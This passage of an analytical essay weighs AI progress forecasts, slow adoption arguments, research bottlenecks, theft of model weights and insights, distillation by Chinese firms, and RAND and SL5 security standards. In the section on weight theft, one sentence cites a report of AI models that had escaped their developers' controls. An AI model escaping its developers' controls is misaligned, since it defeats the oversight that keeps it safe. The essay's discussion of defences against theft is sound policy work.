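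Kannegieter thought that an AI researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But an agent can still finish a long task if it runs its code, sees its errors and repairs them, which is how agents can now do technical work that takes people days. Hallucinations are a greater obstacle where mistakes are hard to spot, as in a legal argument or a summary of unfamiliar research.

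Kannegieter's broadest claim was that scale alone would not produce AGI in three years "without additional innovation". He may well have been right about scale, since much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. But the innovation arrived almost immediately, so his argument gives little reason to expect delay.

Chips and electricity, which he did not mention, now look like more serious limits. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview this autumn that every company now wants twice the computing power it had planned for, and that customers find it extremely difficult to secure any for 2027, as 龙 (Long Yue) reported in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("Latest interview with Google's CEO"). Asianet Newsable reported in November that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, but sees slow grid connections and shortages of memory,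 chip packaging and power equipment holding them back.

A shortage like this will probably affect the most advanced models last. Pichai said that Google's cloud business is giving up revenue so that Google DeepMind has enough computing power, and he called staying at the frontier non-negotiable. Money may run short sooner. Training runs have grown roughly tenfold every two years, mostly because companies spent more on them. Alphabet, Google's parent, already plans to spend up to $205 billion on AI this year, and ten times that would be about $2 trillion. Cheaper chips or giving a larger share of chips to a single training run could help, but spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long. A slowdown in the late 2020s is plausible, though there was no sign of one in 2026, when the main measures of capability rose faster than before.

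### How quickly will people put AI to use?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact," they write. They object that both optimists and pessimists often treat AI as something like a separate species.

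Their argument depends on separating methods, applications and adoption. Methods are underlying inventions, such as a new language model. Applications are products people build with them. Adoption is people and organisations changing how they work to use those products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with a language model, then a code editor that uses it, then individuals who make simple apps with the editor. The last stage is a longer adaptation, in which software might become highly personalised. Each step has its own pace, and a breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first.

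The essay's historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already caught. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to adopt AI slowly.

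Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on benchmarks. A high score on a bar exam shows that methods have improved, but much of a lawyer's job is nothing like an exam. Their objection is about what the test measures, so it applies even when a model gets a perfect score.

They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. In their view, the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and people can decide how much of it to give to AI. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. On policy, they want governments to reduce uncertainty about the risks and to make society resilient enough to absorb an accident or attack, whichever model is involved. They are wary of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, because a society that relies on locked-up weights is in trouble after a single successful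 theft. This position directly challenges Aschenbrenner's plan.

In a follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argued that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. That November, a joint article with several *AI 2027* authors in the magazine Asterisk made the limits of their position clearer. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how likely that was. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that does not bear on whether it is correct.

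The 2026 figures mostly fit their account. In the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Fortune reported in December, from Census Bureau data, that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, no higher than before, although models had improved greatly.

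These figures are less conclusive than they look. A company counts equally towards McKinsey's 37% whether AI saved it a little money or a great deal, so the figure can stay the same while savings grow. And if half of US employees have used AI at work within four years of ChatGPT's release, it is spreading much faster than electricity did. But using a chatbot occasionally is very different from reorganising a company around AI, as factories were reorganised around electricity, and the profit figures don't suggest that many companies have done this.

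Adoption can also be very quick in some places, including AI labs. At Google, the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Software engineers can try a new tool the day it is released, without waiting for a regulator to approve it. Automated AI research needs only a handful of companies like this to adopt AI, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not slow it.

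### Will automated research feed on itself?

Experts draw opposite conclusions from the growing use of AI inside the labs. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see full automation of AI research approaching and others who see a mundane extension of researchers' existing software tools.

The main argument for the second view is that research has bottlenecks. AI may write code almost instantly, but the experiment that the code is for still needs chips, and a large training run can take months. Suppose a project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 80 of them programming, reading and analysing results, and 20 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the 80 days shrink to 8 but the wait is still 20. The project takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up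 a share *p* of the work by a factor of *k*, the speed-up of the whole is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It implies that each further improvement helps less. Making the 80 days of work a hundred times faster makes the whole project 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast work would make it only 5 times faster, because the 20 days of waiting remain.

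Slow experiments also limit other sciences, often more severely. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Biologists, for example, must wait for cells to grow. AI research has an advantage because its experiments run on computers.

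The waiting time isn't fixed, either. AI could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop the hopeless ones early or make the code more efficient. If it halved the wait to 10 days, the project in the example would take 18 days and be 5.6 times faster. Pichai similarly said that some scarcity is good for his researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms.

Even a hard limit would allow very fast change. With a maximum speed-up of 5, the decade of progress that Aschenbrenner fitted into one year would take two years, and at 3.6 times the old pace it would take a little under three. The extra time would be valuable for making superintelligence safe, but it is short compared with the years Aschenbrenner thinks it takes to build good security.

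Outsiders cannot easily tell how close a lab is to such a limit. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace could fit very different situations. For example, AI could cut the 100-day project to about 50 days by making 56 days of the work ten times faster and leaving the other 44 untouched, in which case the overall speed-up could never exceed about 2.3. It could also reach 50 days by cutting 80 days of the work to 30 and leaving the other 20 untouched, in which case the limit would be 5.

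METR searched for bottlenecks at Anthropic, and its largely redacted results favour the higher limit. Mowshowitz adds that METR found no strongly diminishing returns. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Her calculation depends on the acceleration compounding, which a bottleneck would prevent.

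Fourteen Google DeepMind researchers expect a series of breakthroughs instead of one explosive leap, according to *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, an account of their paper. They concede, however, that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out". They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, so a well-coordinated group of human-level AIs might qualify.

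Google's experience partly supports the sceptics. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for its new model, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, and AI wrote more than three quarters of the production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

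This fits the bottleneck argument, in which AI writes much of the code but the overall pace changes little. Pichai's figures fit it too. He said that within four weeks of getting Argon, Google's developers were producing 30% more code and undoing about a third fewer of their changes. That is a real gain, but if coding is only part of the work, 30% more code would speed up research by less than 30%.

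Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview by 财联社 (Cailian Press), also quotes him crediting investments that the lab chose to make six or seven months earlier, and he said that the turnaround had not happened overnight.

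Part of the disagreement may be over what "recursive self-improvement" means. It can mean any use of AI to help build the next model, which Google plainly does, or a cycle in which each model makes the next one arrive sooner. Pichai said that this cycle is still far from running by itself. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement, since the safety report came out before three of the four models. Incentives may also have shaped both documents. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value in one day in October, after its spending plans alarmed investors, so its executives have a strong incentive to say that the spending is producing results. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would raise awkward questions about safeguards. The report deserves more weight because it uses measurements, but a few more months of data from the same index would be better evidence than either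 statement.

### What would change the sceptics' minds?

Kannegieter named several tests in advance, and models have since passed the best known of them. He also asked the labs to publish any hidden breakthroughs that answered his objections. His remaining argument is mostly about reliability, and it would no longer hold if AI carried out long research projects without anyone having to check for fabricated results.

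Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that if strong AGI were developed and deployed soon, it would disprove their claim that AI is a normal technology. Less dramatic evidence could also count against them, such as hospitals, courts and banks handing consequential decisions to AI within a few years, or company profits jumping soon after a new model came out. Another year in which models improve greatly and profits hardly move would strengthen their case.

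Someone who expects bottlenecks to slow progress should change their mind if research keeps accelerating while the supply of computing power grows at its old rate. An upward bend in Google's index would be good evidence, because Google has so far reported none. The clearest proof would be a lab's research running at five times the old pace, but a lab that waited for that before starting on security would have little time left to build it.

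Slow adoption also gives the labs only limited protection, because a thief could skip much of the process. A state that stole a model's weights could give the model to one agency with enough chips, to search for software flaws or work on the country's own AI, without having to persuade insurers or retrain nurses. Armies and intelligence services are often slow to adopt new technology, so the benefit might not be immediate. But the model could be valuable to them long before it raised any company's profits.

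## What could be stolen, and how much would it matter?

A state that stole a model's weights could start using the model almost at once. Stolen algorithmic insights would pay off more slowly, because the thief would still have to train a model, but they could stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two. Newer models will overtake the stolen one, but a better training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on.

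Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it in 2017 could have made every language model they trained from then on much easier to use, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

### Weights and insights

A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are harder to contain. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief could get it from any of these. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The transformer, the basic design of most leading language models, is so compact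 that experts at their workshop thought an idea like it could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

Weights and insights overlap, since a thief can learn some of the training methods from the weights. The value of insights also depends more on who steals them. A training recipe is of little direct use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to use it, though the group could sell it to someone who has them.

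Aschenbrenner argued for protecting insights first because they could be stolen sooner than the weights that will matter most, those of the first AGI, which do not exist yet. In *Situational Awareness* he accepted that GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the recipe behind them. But he thought researchers were already working out the methods that would produce AGI, such as reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. A rival that learned these methods in 2025 could use them in every later training run.

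A lab therefore has until AGI arrives to protect its weights, but it needs to be ready to protect an insight as soon as its researchers discover it. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the lab finds a crucial method in 2027, it needs security for the method three years earlier than for the weights.

Aschenbrenner thought labs could keep such secrets. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation would give away enough to wipe out a quantitative trading firm's advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. Their success is good evidence that a company can guard ideas that are quick to explain from commercial rivals, but weaker evidence that it can guard them from intelligence agencies, which can use threats and surveillance that a rival trading firm would hardly risk.

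### Who might steal them?

In its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND sorted attackers by how much they can put into a single operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC). The report on insights uses the same five classes:

| Class | Typical attackers | Rough limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
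| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and a lab's own staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but far more access |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, follow the same steps, so a lab at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

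The same state can appear in the table as both an OC4 and an OC5 attacker. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. If a government decided that AI mattered more, it could attack the same lab with a hundred times the budget. Aschenbrenner expected this to happen. In 2024 he thought China had probably not yet grasped what AGI would be worth, and he called that the "saving grace" for the labs.

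Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack on insights, in nine categories. They include hacking, misusing staff logins, eavesdropping, physical entry, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or deceiving employees. Most of these attacks also threaten weights. RAND added six of them for insights, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking.

The 20 experts consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip by accident. They also judged several kinds of attack feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The ratings are informed opinion rather than counts of real attacks, but they fit the one case a court has examined in detail, in which the thief was an employee.

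### The Google case

Linwei Ding, the engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded one of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

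In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

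*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, but in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, Zhisuan, a Beijing investment firm, and three entities connected with that firm. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department accused all five of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets.

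The Ding case is strong evidence that one employee could steal a lot of material over about a year, even at a company that had invested in security for decades. It provides little evidence of a campaign by the Chinese state and doesn't show that China gained much. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them.

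The government did not accuse him of taking model weights either. He mostly took information about computing hardware and the software that runs it, and RAND treats computing power as a separate input from algorithmic insights. But courts only see thieves who get caught, so one engineer's clumsy theft is weak evidence of what a skilled intelligence service could do or has done.

### Copying without a break-in

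American agencies now complain most loudly about distillation, which requires no access to a lab's internal systems. It means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the other model's ability without taking its weights. Labs routinely distil their own models. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) cited Google's cheap, fast Gemini Flash models, which the company distils from larger ones. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House the same month accused groups, mostly Chinese, of distilling American models through disguised accounts.

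SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms of use. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason.

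The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The agencies also said that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence that it did. How much the companies gained is also hard to judge. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that distillation contributed to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and they list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among its targets. But DeepSeek published its R1 paper in January 2025, before either target model came out, so their outputs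 can only have helped later versions.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Distillation matters to the argument for security because guarding the weights does not prevent it. The companies used models that American labs offer to customers. A lab can look for suspicious accounts or limit what a model reveals about its reasoning, but the only sure defence is not to release the model.

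### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. The closest case was a leak in 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the weights soon appeared online. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems, because Meta had given out copies itself.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for over a year, and a skilled spy would try to leave no trace. KQED, reporting in July 2026 on AI models that had escaped their developers' controls, noted that no rule in force required labs to tell the public about such incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that the reviews, which the Financial Times cited on 4 December, describe the theft of weights at the two labs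 as a danger, not as something that has happened.

### What is a lead worth?

Progress in algorithms gives a rough price for stolen insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A lab whose methods are *m* months ahead of a rival's can therefore match the rival's results with less computing power, by a factor of

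*A* = 2^(*m*/8)

A theft that closed a two-year gap would be worth as much to the rival as having eight times (2³) as many chips. Closing a one-year gap would be worth about 2.8 times as many. A rival three months behind could make up the gap with about 30% more chips, and might find that easier than spying.

Aschenbrenner valued the secrets much more highly, as equivalent to multiplying a rival's computing power by 10 to 100. At RAND's rate, a lab would need a lead of about 27 months for its secrets to be worth a factor of 10, and nearly four and a half years for a factor of 100. His estimate therefore depends on his forecast that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also guessed that US export controls on chips made computing power perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. If so, a one-year lead in algorithms is worth about as much as the controls,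 and a three-month lead is worth far less.

The formula could undervalue some insights. It measures how much more cheaply a lab can reach the same result, but an occasional discovery lets models do something the old method could not achieve at any affordable scale. Aschenbrenner had such discoveries in mind when he wrote that, without new methods, China would be stuck once it ran out of text to train on. An average over 11 years also hides large differences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

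A lead of a few months is also worth more when research speeds up. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the halving time would fall to four months and a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 1.7. If they improved ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner imagined they would once AI did the research, the same lead would be worth a factor of about 13.

### Would rivals catch up anyway?

Critics can point out that the followers are already close behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If those gaps came entirely from better algorithms, stealing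 the algorithms would be worth a factor of 1.3 in general and 1.7 to 1.8 in cybersecurity.

The real value could be lower still, because Chinese labs also have less computing power. A lab that stays three months behind with far fewer chips may have methods just as good as the leader's. According to public reports that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with about a tenth of the computing power used for leading American models, and they still competed with those models on several tests. On this view, a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back more than a lack of knowledge does.

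But Chinese labs may be this close partly because they copy. If the US agencies are right about distillation, the three-month gap shows how far behind Chinese labs are when they can train on the outputs of American models, and it would be wider if they could not. In written testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described distillation as a way to build near-frontier models without costly innovation. The small gap therefore can't be used to argue that copying hardly matters, because copying may be what keeps it small.

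Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that labs have not released. METR saw scores for several of these at Anthropic. A rival cannot distil a model it cannot query, so if a lab kept its best model for its own research, the rival would have to make the same discoveries itself or steal them. Distillation therefore reduces the value of theft only while labs sell access to their best models.

A similar objection to worrying about stolen weights is that they soon lose most of their value if anyone can download a comparable open-weight model three to six months later. This seems right for a company that wants to sell AI services. But a stolen copy is still useful to a criminal or a spy, who could strip out its safeguards and use it without the developer watching or cutting off access. In the months before an open-weight equivalent appears, they might also use it to find software flaws that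 defenders have not yet fixed.

Aschenbrenner adds that the United States tries hard to keep smaller states from getting nuclear weapons, even though they would remain far behind it if they did. He applies the same reasoning to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which might do great harm with a stolen model without catching up with the leading labs. This argument is stronger for future models than for current ones, because it depends on the stolen model being much more dangerous than any model those states could download.

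### Would a thief have enough chips?

Running a stolen model takes computing power, which is scarce. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. China has far more chips than Russia but is short of them too. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

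How much a shortage of chips protects the labs depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. An intelligence agency looking for software flaws has no customers to serve, so it would need only a small fraction of OpenAI's chips. A lab automating its research would need more, both to run many copies of the model and to carry out the experiments they designed. The shortage is therefore most helpful against automated research, the use that worries Aschenbrenner most.

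He fears that China could steal a model able to do AI research just before American labs use it to speed up their own work. China could then automate its research too, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish.

Suppose an American lab is one year of progress ahead of a Chinese rival, measured at the current pace, when it builds a model that makes its research ten times faster. Over the next year the American lab makes ten years of progress and the rival makes one, which widens the gap to ten years. But if the rival steals the model on the first day and can use it equally well, both make ten years of progress and the gap stays at one year, which the rival can now cover in about five weeks. Aschenbrenner's fear of a race with only a month or two between the leaders follows from this arithmetic.

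If the rival has fewer chips and the stolen model makes its research only five times faster, it finishes the year six years of progress behind. The shortage preserves most of the American lead, but the theft still cuts it from ten years to six. Aschenbrenner would not rely on the shortage lasting, because he thinks China may be able to build more power stations and data centres than the United States. Current limits on China's chips make that less of a threat in the next year or two than later.

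No known model could yet set this off. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and Anthropic already sells access to the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2. A rival lab that stole the weights would have some advantage over an ordinary customer, but the theft would not transform its research. Weights would be much more valuable if a lab built a true automated researcher and kept it in-house. Lifland and colleagues expect a model of roughly that ability in 2027, so the weights of a lab's best model, which are only moderately valuable now, could be decisive within about a year.

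### Did the breakthroughs leak to China?

Aschenbrenner forecast that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China by June 2026. Nobody knows yet which breakthroughs will be key, but he named reinforcement learning as a leading candidate, and it has since driven much of the progress in reasoning. OpenAI showed what reinforcement learning could do with o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained the same general way, four months later. China therefore had this breakthrough well before his deadline, but that doesn't show that anyone leaked it.

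DeepSeek could have worked out much of the method itself. OpenAI's release of o1 showed every other lab that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, which was valuable to know even without the details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Researchers had also been publishing work on reinforcement learning for decades. DeepSeek then described its approach in a paper, so it understood the method well enough to explain it, though a leak could still have helped it early on.

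Distillation is another possible source. The US agencies say that DeepSeek was training on American models' outputs from late 2024, early enough to help with R1. If so, the company copied some of the results of American research by querying a product rather than by obtaining a secret from inside a lab, so stronger protection for OpenAI's documents and staff would not have prevented it.

There is no public evidence that an insider or a spy passed on the method behind o1. Such a leak could be hard to detect, since it might take only one conversation. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. The distillation campaigns are some evidence against that, because companies that had the labs' code would have had less reason to run networks of disguised accounts to collect models' answers.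 But a spy agency might not share what it steals with private companies.

On the public evidence, Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the breakthrough, but that evidence does not show that China got it the way he predicted. The damage was also less final than he expected, because the best American models were still about three months ahead of their open-weight Chinese rivals in December 2026. He could reply that the labs would be years ahead by now if they had kept their secrets. The size of the gap cannot settle this, because either fast independent research or a steady leak could explain it.

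If rivals learned mainly from released products and published papers, better security at the American labs in 2024 would have delayed those rivals by a few months at most. Security would do more to protect a training method that leaves no visible sign in the finished model, or one that a lab uses only on models it never releases. Such a method would also test his claim better, because if a Chinese lab adopted it soon afterwards without a product or paper to study, a leak would be much harder to dismiss.

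## How long does strong security take to build?

Aschenbrenner thought that protecting AGI from states would take years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examined what the work would involve, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier labs and 6 government security specialists. RAND's researchers thought that a lab could put most of the urgent measures in place within about a year if it made them a priority. Defences against the most capable states could take much longer, five years for example.

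### RAND's five levels

For each security level, RAND listed the minimum measures that its experts thought would stop the matching class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Would probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
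| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the lab's own staff | Very few people with access to weights, two-person approval of sensitive code, regular screening of staff, elite teams hired to attack the lab |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Weights on physically separate machines, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, tight limits on who may supply hardware and software |

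SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover theft by employees, although RAND counts this among the biggest risks for a lab at that level. At SL3, a lab must assume an attacker already has a staff login or knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. Another 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 could have limited access. The security team would have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger.

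SL4 is a bigger change because the lab stops trusting software for its most important protections and builds them into hardware, which may require setting up its data centres differently. RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of many secret software flaws. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

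In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". It knew of no way to protect an internet-connected model from a capable state determined to steal it. It also expected that labs would need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place, a need it raised at no other level.

RAND did not give a timetable for each level. Its one-year list is mainly SL2 and SL3 measures, such as moving every copy of the weights to a few monitored machines, giving fewer people access and hiring outside experts to attack the system. The five-year figure applies to defences against the most capable states, so SL4 would fall somewhere in between. RAND suggests that a lab in a hurry find the slowest measures at the higher levels and start on them while it finishes the lower ones. The slowest measure would then largely determine the lead time.

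RAND did not break the five years into stages, and its experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lead time is about a year if the first group is right, but if the second is right, no amount of preparation would be enough against such an operation.

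### A draft plan for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what a lab would have to build. The task force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, has drawn on about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs. The draft covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead.

The assumed attacker belongs to RAND's strongest class, OC5, and has access and equipment that a state has built up over decades. The main intended user is a lab close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The lab could therefore afford to take the model off the internet, which would avoid the problem that RAND could not solve.

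The design has two zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, although encrypted lines may join its sites. The inner zone consists of "Weight Enclaves", which hold the protected models. Any work that needs the weights themselves, such as training or running a model, happens in an enclave, where machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can try out new code more freely in the outer zone and send requests to the model from there. Each enclave must fit within one building and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives.

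Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on the standards for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could use to reconstruct data. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The exact rules depend on whether the lab wants to stop only the theft of weights or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights. The lab has to choose before it builds, because much of the shielding is built into the structure.

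Secure chips may take even longer to develop. An ordinary server can read the memory of the AI chips attached to it, so a hacker who controls the server may be able to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can block such access, encrypt what they send to one another and detect physical tampering. A manufacturer has to include these features before sending a design to the factory, so a lab that asks for them later must wait for another generation of chips.

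Progress on at least one of these features has been slow. In 2024, RAND noted that confidential computing on AI chips, which seals off data while a chip processes it, did not protect against physical attack. Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues reported that commercial chipmakers still did not try to defend against such attacks. The engineering may be hard, or few customers may have asked for this protection.

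Staff are a problem because a lab cannot investigate them as thoroughly as a government can. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, give an example from Nevo, RAND's lead author, of the risk from even trusted employees. If 50 people can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

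With RAND's limit of 20 people, the chance of at least one leaker is still about 33%. If a theft needed two dishonest people, the chance of having them in the group would be only about 6%, and they would also have to find each other. These figures assume that each person has a 98% chance of being honest, which is only an illustration, and that one person's dishonesty is unrelated to another's. The difference still shows why Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve critical operations and at least two present in the protected areas.

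They also propose five grades of staff vetting, with fresh checks every 13 to 18 months. They doubt that private checks will be good enough and think labs may need the government's help. It takes time to set up such a programme and to work out which checks and monitoring the law allows in each place where the lab has staff.

### Why 2028 or 2029?

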